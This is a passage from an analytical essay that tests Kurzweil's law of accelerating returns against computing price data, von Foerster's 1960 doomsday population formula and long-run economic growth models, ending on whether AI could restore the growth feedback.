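Individual technologies still run into limits. Kurzweil calls each basic method a paradigm and accepts that it follows an S-curve, but he argues that a new paradigm takes over when the old one nears its ceiling. He counted five so far in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, and by then others were already using transistors in radios. The fifth paradigm underlies Moore's law, the observation by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional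 circuits to replace it.

The takeover of an old technology by a new one is the least secure part of the law. Trouble with an old technology gives researchers a reason to look for a new one, but it does not ensure that they will find one or that it will improve faster. Aircraft makers had a similar incentive when airliner speeds levelled off in Platt's time, but no faster paradigm took over. Kurzweil answered objections about limits by arguing that an evolutionary process draws on its own accumulated order and on the variety of its surroundings, and that both are "relatively unbounded". That may be so, but even if the supply of ideas is unlimited, the rate at which new ones arrive need not rise.

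Kurzweil also needed a common measure to apply the law to both bacteria and computers. He chose "order", which he defined as how well information fits a purpose, and in biology the purpose is survival. Bacteria have survived for more than three billion years, so it is hard to see why they should score lower than people.

The political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that Kurzweil came to read a purpose into the history of the universe. He traced the growth of order back to the Big Bang, described it as the "meaning" and "purpose" of technological change, and called the singularity our "destiny". In their view, this lets him present as certain what others, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, present as likely. They think some later writers kept this certainty without the cosmology. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, comes close to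 treating technology as a force with its own fate.

This criticism weakens the claim that the singularity is inevitable, but it does not affect the measurements of computing prices, which do not depend on Kurzweil's beliefs about the universe. Fisher and Severini also find unproven assumptions among Kurzweil's critics. Modis, who treats S-curves as the natural form of growth, fitted one to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent of the population. Internet use in the United States is now around 92 per cent.

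### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, and that the first 100 years' worth would take only 25 years.

Adding up progress under a rising rate is like working out the distance a car covers while it speeds up. If the rate is 1 today and 2^(t/10) after t years, the total for a century is

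∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = (10/ln 2)(2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years.

Counting each decade at the rate it reaches only at its end gives a total of about 20,000 years of progress, since 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) is 20,460. The same shortcut gives the 25-year figure. One decade at twice today's rate and another at four times today's rate give 60 years of progress, and five years at eight times today's rate give the other 40. If the rate instead doubles smoothly over each decade, a century of progress takes about 30 years.

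Kurzweil overstated the total by a little over a third, but this error is minor compared with the lack of any unit of progress. He also suggested that the acceleration was growing, which would raise the total again.

Some of his examples would be true even if nothing were accelerating in his sense, because with any constant doubling time, each doubling adds as much as everything before it. He wrote that the first million instructions per second per thousand dollars took ninety years, and that the industry now added as much every day. The computer scientist Jim Gray similarly noted in *What Next?* (1999) that the next 18 months would bring as much new storage as all the storage ever built.

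### The equations

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil turned the two feedbacks into equations. V is the power of computers, in calculations per second per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build them. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power:

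V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W.

Knowledge then grows exponentially at the constant rate c₁c₂. Better tools therefore speed up progress in absolute terms, but the doubling time stays the same.

To shorten the doubling time, Kurzweil adds N, the resources that people devote to computation, and assumes that N also grows exponentially, as c₃e^(c₄t). The growth of knowledge now depends on resources and power together:

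dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W.

Dividing by W shows that the percentage growth rate of knowledge is proportional to N, so it rises exponentially too. The solution is double exponential growth,

W = A exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)],

where A is a constant. The whole acceleration comes from the assumption about resources. If spending stopped growing, N would be constant and the equation would give ordinary exponential growth again.

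The 2001 essay contains the same model with a mistaken solution. Its formula has t squared in the exponent, so the growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. That is faster than exponential growth but much slower than double exponential growth. Kurzweil corrected the solution in the appendix.

He also derived the double exponential in another way, by asking how strongly knowledge feeds its own growth. If dW/dt is proportional to a power of W above the first, such as W², the result is the finite-time singularity discussed earlier. Kurzweil rejected this result because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. He preferred a weaker feedback, based on the idea that a network of n users has a value proportional to n log n:

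dW/dt = W + W ln W.

Kurzweil gave the solution as exp(eᵗ), which solves the equation only if the first W on the right is dropped. The correct solution is exp(Keᵗ − 1), where K depends on the starting value. This is still a double exponential, so the error matters little. The choice of feedback matters far more. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, valued a network of n users in proportion to n², and with that rule the same reasoning would lead to a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil based his case for n log n on the Internet's value to its users, which is weak evidence for how knowledge grows.

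### The curve through 49 machines

The data behind the law are the speeds and prices of 49 well-known calculators and computers, from the machines that processed the 1890 US census to the personal computers of the late 1990s. On a semi-logarithmic plot they bend upward. Kurzweil fitted them with

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11),

where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The formula gives one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and 2.5 billion a second in 2000. Its doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000, which roughly matches the three, two and one in his text. A different choice of machines would move the curve somewhat, but it could not produce a rise of 14 powers of ten.

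The fit is hard to reconcile with the equations. The model makes the growth rate of computer power proportional to N, the spending on computation. This growth rate rises 3.4-fold over the twentieth century in the fitted curve, so spending should have risen only 3.4-fold. It actually rose many thousandfold, from a small trade in tabulators and mechanical calculators to the "one trillion dollars per year" that Kurzweil gives for 2005. Extra spending must have added far less to the pace of progress than he assumes.

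The curve also fits badly with Kurzweil's estimate of 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century. Its growth rate doubles every 57 years, not every decade as the estimate assumes. If a year of progress is the number of doublings in computing power that the formula gives for the year 2000, the century contains just under 200 years of progress. If it is instead the number of calculations per second added in 2000, the same formula gives about 10⁴⁹ years.

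Taken literally, the formula implies that $1,000 will buy more than 10⁵⁸ calculations a second in 2100. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. By the formula, a one-kilogram computer costing $1,000 would pass this limit in about 2090, but Kurzweil wrote that, according to his models, computing would not approach the limits of matter and energy this century.

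Progress may still have accelerated before 2000. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested this on six series of data: storage, bandwidth and computing speed, each with and without adjusting for cost. Five of the series go back to the nineteenth century. They used only record-breaking performances and allowed for correlation between the errors of neighbouring points. Their main formula gives exponential growth when a parameter λ is zero, and doubling times that fall steadily to zero at a finite date when λ is negative. They rejected constant doubling times because λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series.

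Nagy and colleagues could not determine which faster curve was right. They compared their formula with Kurzweil's double exponential and with two ordinary exponentials joined at a break. On a measure that penalizes extra parameters, the broken exponential scored better than their formula in five of the six series, and their formula scored better than the double exponential in four. They considered these differences too small to be decisive and the singularity dates too uncertain to be useful.

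The broken exponential, in which growth speeds up once and then continues at a steady rate, matters because it involves no law of acceleration. The economist William Nordhaus had found such a break in computing around the Second World War, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. Nagy and colleagues warned that anyone who allows one break has no reason to exclude later ones, so this curve predicts poorly. But the data, which end in the early 2000s, did not support Kurzweil's curve any better.

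Single technologies usually show no acceleration. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites many studies in which each technology improves by a constant percentage a year over the long term, even if its progress looks like an S-curve over short periods. This is consistent with Nagy and colleagues' result if the speed-ups came when one technology replaced another, as Kurzweil believes. In that case, the doubling time would shrink further only if the next technology improved faster than the current one.

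### What happened after 2000

Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, found that several trends had already broken. Kurzweil's 2005 book showed processor clock speeds rising exponentially until 2016, but their exponential growth stopped in 2004. The number of memory cells on a chip once quadrupled every three years, but between 2006 and 2010 it only doubled. Hard drives temporarily became more expensive after floods in Thailand damaged factories in 2011. Muehlhauser and Rieber's data still showed exponential growth in computations per dollar.

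They also cleared up a dispute between Kurzweil and the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi, who had denied that computing followed exponential trends. Kurzweil answered that in 1967 he had used a computer that cost several million dollars and ran at a quarter of a million instructions a second, and that he had recently bought one 4,000 times as fast for $2,000. But Tuomi meant that the doubling time had not been constant, and he had never claimed that progress was linear. Comparing two machines gives an average doubling time but cannot show whether the doubling time changed.

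Clock speeds stalled because of heat. Until about 2004, smaller transistors used proportionately less power, so a chip could hold more of them and run faster without getting hotter. When this stopped being true, manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead, which helps only with work that can be split up. Consistent with this, Coyle and Hampton (2023) found in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* that the speed of single tasks improved more slowly from about 2005, while the number of tasks a computer could complete in a given time kept to its old trend until about 2015. They concluded that the fall in the cost of computing did not slow until the mid-2010s.

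Other measurements show an earlier slowdown. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reports that hardware prices fell at a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years between 2011 and 2017. In four series that AI Impacts collected for the faster period before that, computing power per dollar grew tenfold every 3.5 to 4 years, doubling in a little over a year. Kurzweil was therefore about right for the time when he wrote.

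Most AI programs run on graphics processors, or GPUs. *Trends in GPU price performance*, by the research institute Epoch AI, examined 470 models released from 2006 to 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. Epoch AI's later study, *Chip performance per dollar*, covers AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 and weights each by the money spent on it. Performance per dollar grew by 49 per cent a year, a doubling time of 1.7 years (range 1.4 to 2.3). It hardly rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

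The last column of the table is the average doubling time over each period according to Kurzweil's formula.

| Period | What the figure covers | Reported doubling time (years) | Formula (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910–1950 | Kurzweil's machines | 3 | 2.8 |
| 1950–1966 | Kurzweil's machines | 2 | 2.0 |
| About 2001 | Kurzweil's machines | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2006–2021 | GPUs | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 2011–2017 | Computer hardware | 3.0–4.8 | 1.0 |
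| 2023–2025 | AI chips | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Doubling times lengthened after the early 2000s instead of continuing to shrink. They may have shortened again in the past few years, but they are still longer than the one year that Kurzweil reported in 2001. The rows measure different things, so the differences between the last three are uncertain. But none of the ranges for these studies includes a doubling time as short as the formula's.

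The formula also overestimates performance. It gives 10¹⁶ calculations a second for $1,000 in 2023. The forum post *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023) gives figures 80 to 190 times lower, between 5 × 10¹³ and 1.3 × 10¹⁴, for four chips on sale that year. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a critical essay, also finds a shortfall of two orders of magnitude in Kurzweil's own later data. The 2001 essay allowed for the use, from 2000 onwards, of simple neural network operations, which Kurzweil expected to cost at most a hundredth as much as conventional calculations. Most of the chips' figures are for this kind of arithmetic.

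The forum post defended Kurzweil's curve. It argued that a doubling time of two or three years describes only the GPU paradigm, which is levelling off as every paradigm does, and that the long curve "has held up for 123 years". The new GPU looks close to the line on the post's chart, but Katja Grace (2017) of AI Impacts had already explained why such charts are misleading about recent years. If the vertical axis covers ten or fifteen powers of ten, an error of a factor of three hardly shows, and neither does recent progress of half a power of ten.

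The post also claims that anyone in the past century who used a plain exponential for a ten-year forecast would have predicted too little growth. Since 2000, a plain exponential would have predicted too much. At the formula's growth rate for 2000, with no further acceleration, $1,000 would have bought about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second in 2023, over ten times as many as the best chip on the post's list. The post's curve implies roughly an eightfold improvement from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, but Epoch AI measured a 2.5-fold improvement.

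A new paradigm could still bring computing back towards the curve, and past prices cannot rule that out. But if every slowdown is treated as the end of one paradigm, and the next may arrive at any time, no slowdown can count as evidence against the law.

Supporters could also cite *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which found that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has fallen five- to tenfold a year for the most advanced models. At that rate, a dollar buys twice as much every four or five months. Chips account for only a small part of the decline, and better software, smaller models and competition presumably explain much of the rest. This is far faster than Kurzweil's curve, but a single average rate over a few years cannot show whether the doubling time is shrinking. It also measures the price of AI performance, whereas Kurzweil's forecasts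 were about hardware.

### Diminishing returns

Several critics have argued that new advances are getting harder to achieve. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner took about 7,200 events from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each decade by world population. This rate peaked in 1873. By 2005 it had fallen to seven important developments a year per billion people, about the same as in 1600. US patents per head peaked in 1915.

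Huebner measured innovation per person, whereas the acceleration argument is about the total pace of change. Seven developments per billion people per year meant about four a year in 1600 and about 45 in 2005, because the population had grown so much. His result does suggest that innovation per person had fallen, but it depends on a historian's selection, as Kurzweil's milestones do. Historians may also need decades to recognize which recent inventions were important, which would make the latest years look less innovative than they were.

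The futurist John Smart, who led the Acceleration Studies Foundation, replied that innovation increasingly happens inside machines, where people do not notice it as separate inventions. A modern car contains thousands of improvements in software and electronics that no historian will list. This is a reasonable objection to counting events, but it could be used to explain away almost any decline in the count. Hidden improvements in computers should increase what a dollar buys, and by that measure progress slowed after the early 2000s.

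Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made the argument about difficulty in a 2011 *Technology Review* article, "The Singularity Isn't Near". They objected that Kurzweil's law only claims that past rates of progress predict future ones, and that such claims can stop holding. They argued that faster hardware would not be enough for human-level AI, because the software would require a deep scientific understanding of human thought. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow progress toward that understanding, because the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become.

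Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks, because the genome contains it. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, which compress to about 50 million, and he attributed half of that to the brain. He concluded that the brain's trillions of connections must come from a much smaller set of repeated patterns. He also compared technology to a gas, whose overall behaviour physicists can predict although they cannot predict the path of any one molecule.

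The genome limits the inherited information, but the consequences of a short description can be very hard to work out. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet people have studied the game for over two thousand years. Kurzweil's comparison of technical progress with a gas assumes what he needs to prove. Physicists trust the gas laws because they can derive them from the behaviour of molecules, but nobody has similarly derived a rate of technical progress from what inventors do.

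Neither Kurzweil nor Allen and Greaves foresaw how AI would advance. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil called reverse-engineering the brain the "most compelling" way to produce the software of intelligence, and Allen and Greaves also thought progress would depend on understanding human thought. Large neural networks have since acquired many abilities by training on text and other data, without a detailed theory of the brain. This counts against Allen and Greaves's forecast for AI, but the complexity brake may still slow other research.

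The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured something very similar in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working to improve it. They estimated the number of researchers for computer chips by dividing semiconductor firms' research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

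Transistor density grew at a steady rate of about 35 per cent a year from the early 1970s to 2014, in line with Moore's law. Over the same period, the number of researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by about 6.8 per cent a year, halving roughly every ten years. Bloom and his colleagues also found declines in agriculture and medicine. Fisher and Severini report that research productivity for the whole American economy halves about every 13 years.

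The percentage growth rate is the right measure for testing Kurzweil, because his second feedback makes that rate proportional to the resources N. If N rose 18-fold, the doubling time of transistor density should have fallen from two years to about six weeks, but it stayed at two years. One can object that productivity rose if it means the absolute gain per person, since a researcher in 2014 added far more transistors to a chip than one in 1971, and that some of the spending went on improvements other than density.

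A small change to his equation removes the discrepancy. Suppose that existing knowledge helps research a little less than proportionally, so that

dW/dt = cNW^φ,

where c is a constant and φ is below 1. The growth rate is then cN/W^(1 − φ), which rises with the number of researchers and falls as knowledge accumulates. It stays constant if N grows at 1 − φ times the rate of W. For chips, 6.8 divided by 35 is about 0.2, so φ is about 0.8. Kurzweil's double exponential requires φ to be 1, and a finite-time singularity with constant resources requires it to be greater than 1. At 0.8, the feedback is real and strong, but an exponentially growing research effort produces only ordinary exponential growth.

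If research effort stopped growing, the same equation implies that the growth rate of 35 per cent would halve in about 14 years and the doubling time would lengthen from two years to four. By this estimate, Moore's law lasted as long as it did because the industry doubled its research effort about every ten years, which it cannot do indefinitely with human researchers alone.

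## World population and economic output as a test of accelerating growth

World population, like the price of computing, can be used to test for acceleration without a list of milestones, and its unit, one person, is the same in any century. Economic output also has a unit, but it is a less consistent measure because economists have to compare the value of goods across periods when many of them did not exist. In 1960 three researchers published a formula in which world population becomes infinite on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

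### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American specialist in cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, worked on the formula with two students at the University of Illinois. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) begins with the standard account of animal populations. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so each additional fly lowers the growth rate, and the population follows an S-curve. They argued that people may be different because they communicate and form coalitions. In game theory terms, a population that cooperates closely enough acts as a single player against nature. A larger coalition may be better at reducing hazards and improving living conditions, so the growth rate could rise with population size.

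In their model N is the population and a is its growth rate:

dN/dt = aN, with a = a₀N^(1/k).

The solution is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where t₀ is the date at which the population becomes infinite. They fitted the constants to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, after removing figures that seemed merely copied from one another. The fit gave t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹ and k = 0.990 ± 0.009, so that

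N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99.

Because k is so close to 1, the curve is almost exactly the hyperbola C/(T − t), so when the population doubles, its percentage growth rate also about doubles. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7 per cent.

A good fit shows that population grew roughly as the formula requires, but it doesn't show that cooperation was the reason. Any process that makes the growth rate proportional to the population leads to the same curve.

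It is also unclear how seriously von Foerster meant the date. The .87 falls in mid-November, and Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) points out that November 13 was his birthday. TIME (1960) reported that he did not expect an infinite population and wanted to draw attention to the need for birth control. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern draws on von Foerster's papers to show that he wrote a withering reply to one letter before learning it was a joke.

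### The formula against the record

Critics objected to the paper at once, and *Science* printed several letters in 1961, including one from the demographer Ansley Coale. Some critics called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), and von Foerster and his students defended both the mathematics and the conclusions. In 1962 the public health statistician Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would prove unreliable in record time. Another objection, recounted in Newkey-Burden's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), was that the nine months of pregnancy limit how fast a population can double.

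The biological objection was sound. The highest national birth rates on record are a little over 50 a year per thousand people, so even if nobody died, a population with such a birth rate would grow by only about 5 per cent a year. The formula requires faster growth than that from about 2007, and a doubling time below nine months from 2025. The formula was therefore certain to fail before its final date, but the objection gives no reason to expect it to fail in the 1960s or 1970s.

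The formula fit world population well for three decades. It gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, when there were about 3 billion. The table continues the comparison with rounded United Nations estimates. The formula's values are for the start of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Difference | Growth in the formula (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
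| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | +13% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | +6% | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | −11% | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | −36% | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | −70% | 14 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | −96% | 114 | 0.8 |

The debate in *Science* continued for decades. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists the mathematician James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Both titles fit the figures of the time. In 1987 the world had about 5 billion people, while the formula gave under 4.7 billion. Population was still ahead in 1994, halfway from the original paper's publication to doomsday, as the mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, but it fell behind at about that time.

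The departure from the formula appeared earlier in the growth rate. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen's point that the rate peaked in the early 1960s, just after the paper came out. By 1987 population was growing at about 1.8 per cent a year, whereas the formula required 2.5 per cent. This shortfall was hidden for years because population had moved ahead of the formula in the 1960s, and a total responds slowly to a change in its growth rate.

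In the formula, the time left until population becomes infinite is 0.99 divided by the growth rate. The peak rate of about 2.2 per cent in 1963 implies a date of about 2008, the rate in 1990 implies the mid-2040s, and today's rate implies the middle of the next century. The date would have stayed the same if population had kept growing hyperbolically, but it has moved later as growth has slowed.

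As the original date approached, *Science* published a retrospective by the economist Javier Birchenall. According to Nautilus, Birchenall says the hyperbola consistently beat conventional projections, which repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s. He blames its failure on von Foerster's assumption that the demography of his time was permanent. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replied that von Foerster's paper was never meant as a forecast and that its larger point was how a society might regulate itself.

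Both can be right. Von Foerster and his colleagues called for a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady, so they expected people to intervene. But they also thought the growth would continue without intervention, and wrote that the gap between birth and death rates was "widening every minute". The gap stopped widening within a few years, although nobody built a peoplo-stat.

### Why population left the curve

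Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that the world would have to cut its birth rate by about half, to an average family of just over two children, to stop population growth. They mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on larger families as possible methods. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, and women have a little over two children on average, down from about five.

Some governments used coercion, most notoriously China with its one-child policy, but fertility also fell in countries that used none. Pielke (2026), in *Doomsday Friday*, attributes the decline to rising incomes, more schooling and the growth of cities. The Czech broadcaster ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026) adds contraception, family planning and lower child mortality. When nearly all children survive, parents who want two grown children no longer need to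 have five.

In what demographers call the demographic transition, death rates fall first and population grows quickly, then birth rates fall and growth slows. The record growth of the 1960s came when medicine and sanitation had reduced deaths in poor countries but families were still large. Population is still growing because people live longer and because earlier growth left many young adults, who are now having children. The United Nations projects a peak of about 10.3 billion people in the 2080s.

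The demographic transition matters to the acceleration argument because it reversed one link in the feedback between technology and population. For most of history, better technology meant more food, and more food meant more surviving children. In richer societies, the same progress led people to have fewer children. Population fell below the hyperbolic trend long before it reached any physical limit on food or space, so an estimate of those limits would not have predicted the change.

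### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster never explained how a larger coalition improves living conditions. The economist Michael Kremer gave a more specific mechanism in "Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990" (1993). A new idea can help everyone who learns of it, and inventing it takes the same work however many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas.

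In a simple form of the model, A is the level of technology and the amount of land is fixed. Output is AN^α, with α below 1, because each additional worker has less land to work with and adds less. Following Malthus, Kremer assumes that population rises whenever income per person is above subsistence and falls when it is below. Population therefore settles at the number that technology can feed, which is proportional to A^(1/(1 − α)). Technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of potential inventors:

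dA/dt = gAN.

The growth rate of the population is then the growth rate of technology divided by 1 − α:

(dN/dt)/N = gN/(1 − α).

This is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1. The model assumes only that people have ideas, share them, and use the extra food to support a larger population, not that they form a coalition against nature.

Kremer compared growth rates with population levels over a million years and found them roughly proportional until recent times. He also had a more original test. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, the rising sea cut the Americas off from Asia, and Tasmania and Flinders Island off from Australia. From then on, each region had to rely almost entirely on its own inventions. If people produce ideas, the largest regions should have advanced furthest by the time European ships reconnected them. Population density is a rough measure of technology,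 because it shows how many people a given area could feed. Kremer gave these densities for about 1500:

| Region | Land area (millions of km²) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.9 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.03 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.02–0.07 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 |

The order is roughly as predicted. The Americas had farming and cities, Australia had neither, and the people of Flinders Island had died out several thousand years earlier. Tasmania fits less well because its people used simpler tools than Australians did, even though the upper estimate of its population density is higher.

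Five regions is a small sample, and they differed in more than size. Eurasia had wheat, rice, cattle and horses, while Australia had hardly any plants or animals suitable for farming. People had also lived in Africa and Asia far longer than in the Americas. These differences could explain much of the order even if population had no effect on ideas. Still, unlike any of the milestone writers, Kremer worked out a consequence of the feedback and checked it against evidence not used to draw the curve.

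His full model also allows for the demographic transition, in which population growth first rises with income and then falls. Hyperbolic growth therefore ends without any change in how people produce ideas.

### Economic output and its fitted dates

The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated world output for the past two thousand years. The doubling times in the table follow from his average growth rates.

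| Period | Growth of world output (% a year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.15 | 460 |
| 1500–1820 | 0.32 | 220 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.93 | 75 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1 | 33 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8 | 38 |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9 | 14 |
| 1973–2003 | 3.2 | 22 |

The doubling time of world output shrank for almost a thousand years, except during the period of the two world wars. No single exponential can fit this pattern, even if the early figures are wrong by a factor of two. After 1973 the doubling time lengthened, and world output still grows at only about 3 per cent a year. Growth slowed partly because population grew more slowly. Output per person also grew more slowly, partly because Western Europe and Japan had finished rebuilding and catching up with American technology.

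In 2001 the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted curves with a finite-time singularity to world population, world output and stock market indices, and found a common critical date of 2052 ± 10 years. Their curves included oscillations that speed up as the date approaches, which helps the curves follow historical booms and slumps but also makes it easier for them to fit chance fluctuations. They knew that population growth had peaked around 1970 and concluded that the world had already entered the transition to a different regime. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) quotes a passage in which they compare the singularity to a critical point in physics, where a material changes its state.

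Johansen and Sornette also showed that two processes can together produce a singularity that neither would produce alone. Suppose population grows at a rate proportional to technology, and technology grows at a rate proportional to population. If either is fixed, the other grows exponentially. If both can grow, each raises the other's growth rate, and the result is hyperbolic. The break in fertility had such a large effect because once population no longer responds to technology, the remaining half of this feedback loop produces much slower growth.

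Robin Hanson preferred a series of exponentials. In "Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes" (2000), he found that world output over two million years fitted three modes of growth:

| Mode | Doubling time (years) | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 | |
| Farming | 909 | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 | 144-fold |

If another growth mode arrived with a similar speed-up, output would double every one or two weeks. Hanson described the evidence for this as weak, and it rests on only two transitions. The estimate also starts from an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, the rate his fitted curve was approaching. World output has never doubled that quickly, and even in the boom after the Second World War it took about 14 years. Starting from an actual doubling time of about 20 years, the same speed-ups would give a doubling time of one to two months.

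In Hanson's model, nothing becomes infinite at a particular date, because growth within each mode is steady. The model also makes the next acceleration harder to predict, because a new mode might begin with little warning, whereas hyperbolic growth should already be speeding up before the critical date.

David Roodman's "Modeling the Human Trajectory" (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, treats history as partly random. A plague, for example, changes the population from which all later growth starts, so its effects persist. Earlier fits had treated such departures as separate errors around a fixed curve. Roodman added continual random shocks to an equation in which output Y grows at a rate proportional to a power of itself,

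dY/dt = sY^(1 + B),

and obtained a range of possible dates. Fitted to world output since 10,000 BC, the model gave a median date of 2047 for infinite output.

Without the shocks, output in this equation becomes infinite after 1/(Bg) years, where g is the present growth rate. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55, so with growth of 3 per cent a year this would take about 60 years, until the 2080s. The 2047 date therefore requires output to grow much faster than it does now and return to the long-run curve. Roodman did not expect infinite output, but he took the result as a warning that the steady growth of recent decades may be less stable than it looks.

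### The weakness of the early data

Most of the evidence for a smooth hyperbola comes from before 1800, a period with few reliable figures. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, centred his criticism on this problem in "Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?" (2020), arguing that population figures for the distant past are largely guesses and that hyperbolic fits depend heavily on them. Growth clearly accelerated around the Industrial Revolution, but he did not find good evidence that the growth rate had been rising steadily for thousands of years before. A few separate changes, such as the shifts to farming and industry, could explain the same history.

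World population grew more slowly in the first millennium AD than the doomsday formula implies. The formula gives about 95 million people at the time of Christ and about 190 million in the year 1000, a doubling. Modern estimates range from roughly 170 to 300 million at the start of that period and from 250 to 310 million at the end, and some show hardly any growth. The estimates Kremer used also show growth slowing, from about 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 500 BC to less than 0.05 per cent a year in the first thousand years AD.

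Nautilus reports Birchenall's example of this slowdown. Someone in 200 BC who extended the trend since farming began would have expected the world to reach today's population by the year 1000. So population had already fallen below an accelerating curve before the twentieth century. Supporters of the hyperbola can treat the first millennium as a long random setback, as Roodman's model allows. But a thousand-year setback is hard to distinguish from a period in which the feedback was too weak to matter.

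Early output figures add less evidence than they seem to. Nobody recorded the world's income in 5000 BC, so economists usually multiply a population estimate by an assumed income per person close to subsistence. The economist Bradford DeLong, whose series Hanson used, inferred early incomes partly from population growth. A hyperbola fitted to ancient output therefore largely reproduces the one fitted to population.

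Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, also places the decisive change late. He treats the Industrial Revolution as the result of six hard steps, the very improbable transitions described earlier, and uses a statistical test to date its start to about 1700. After that, he argues, the world economy entered a growth spiral, which he compares to cancer developing through several stages. The date depends on his assumption of six steps, for which his model gives no independent evidence. But if growth became self-reinforcing only after 1700, it is a mistake to fit one law to the ten thousand years before.

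Garfinkel's criticism removes the support for a precise exponent or date, but it does not refute the feedback between people and ideas. More people may always have meant more ideas, with wars, disease and the loss of knowledge hiding the effect until populations were large.

### Whether AI could restore the feedback

In *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) described the fall in fertility as cancelling a singularity. Technology used to feed more people, some of whom improved the technology, but extra wealth no longer leads to extra people. AI might restore this feedback loop by turning money into researchers, since a company could build more computers instead of waiting twenty years for children to grow up.

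Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy developed this argument in "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Growth?" (2021), which defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year. He argues that growth accelerated in the past because higher output paid for more machines and research and also led to more workers. After the demographic transition, higher output no longer increased the number of workers, and growth became steadier over the last century. If AI could do everything human workers do, output could be invested in additional labour, and growth would accelerate in the standard growth models.

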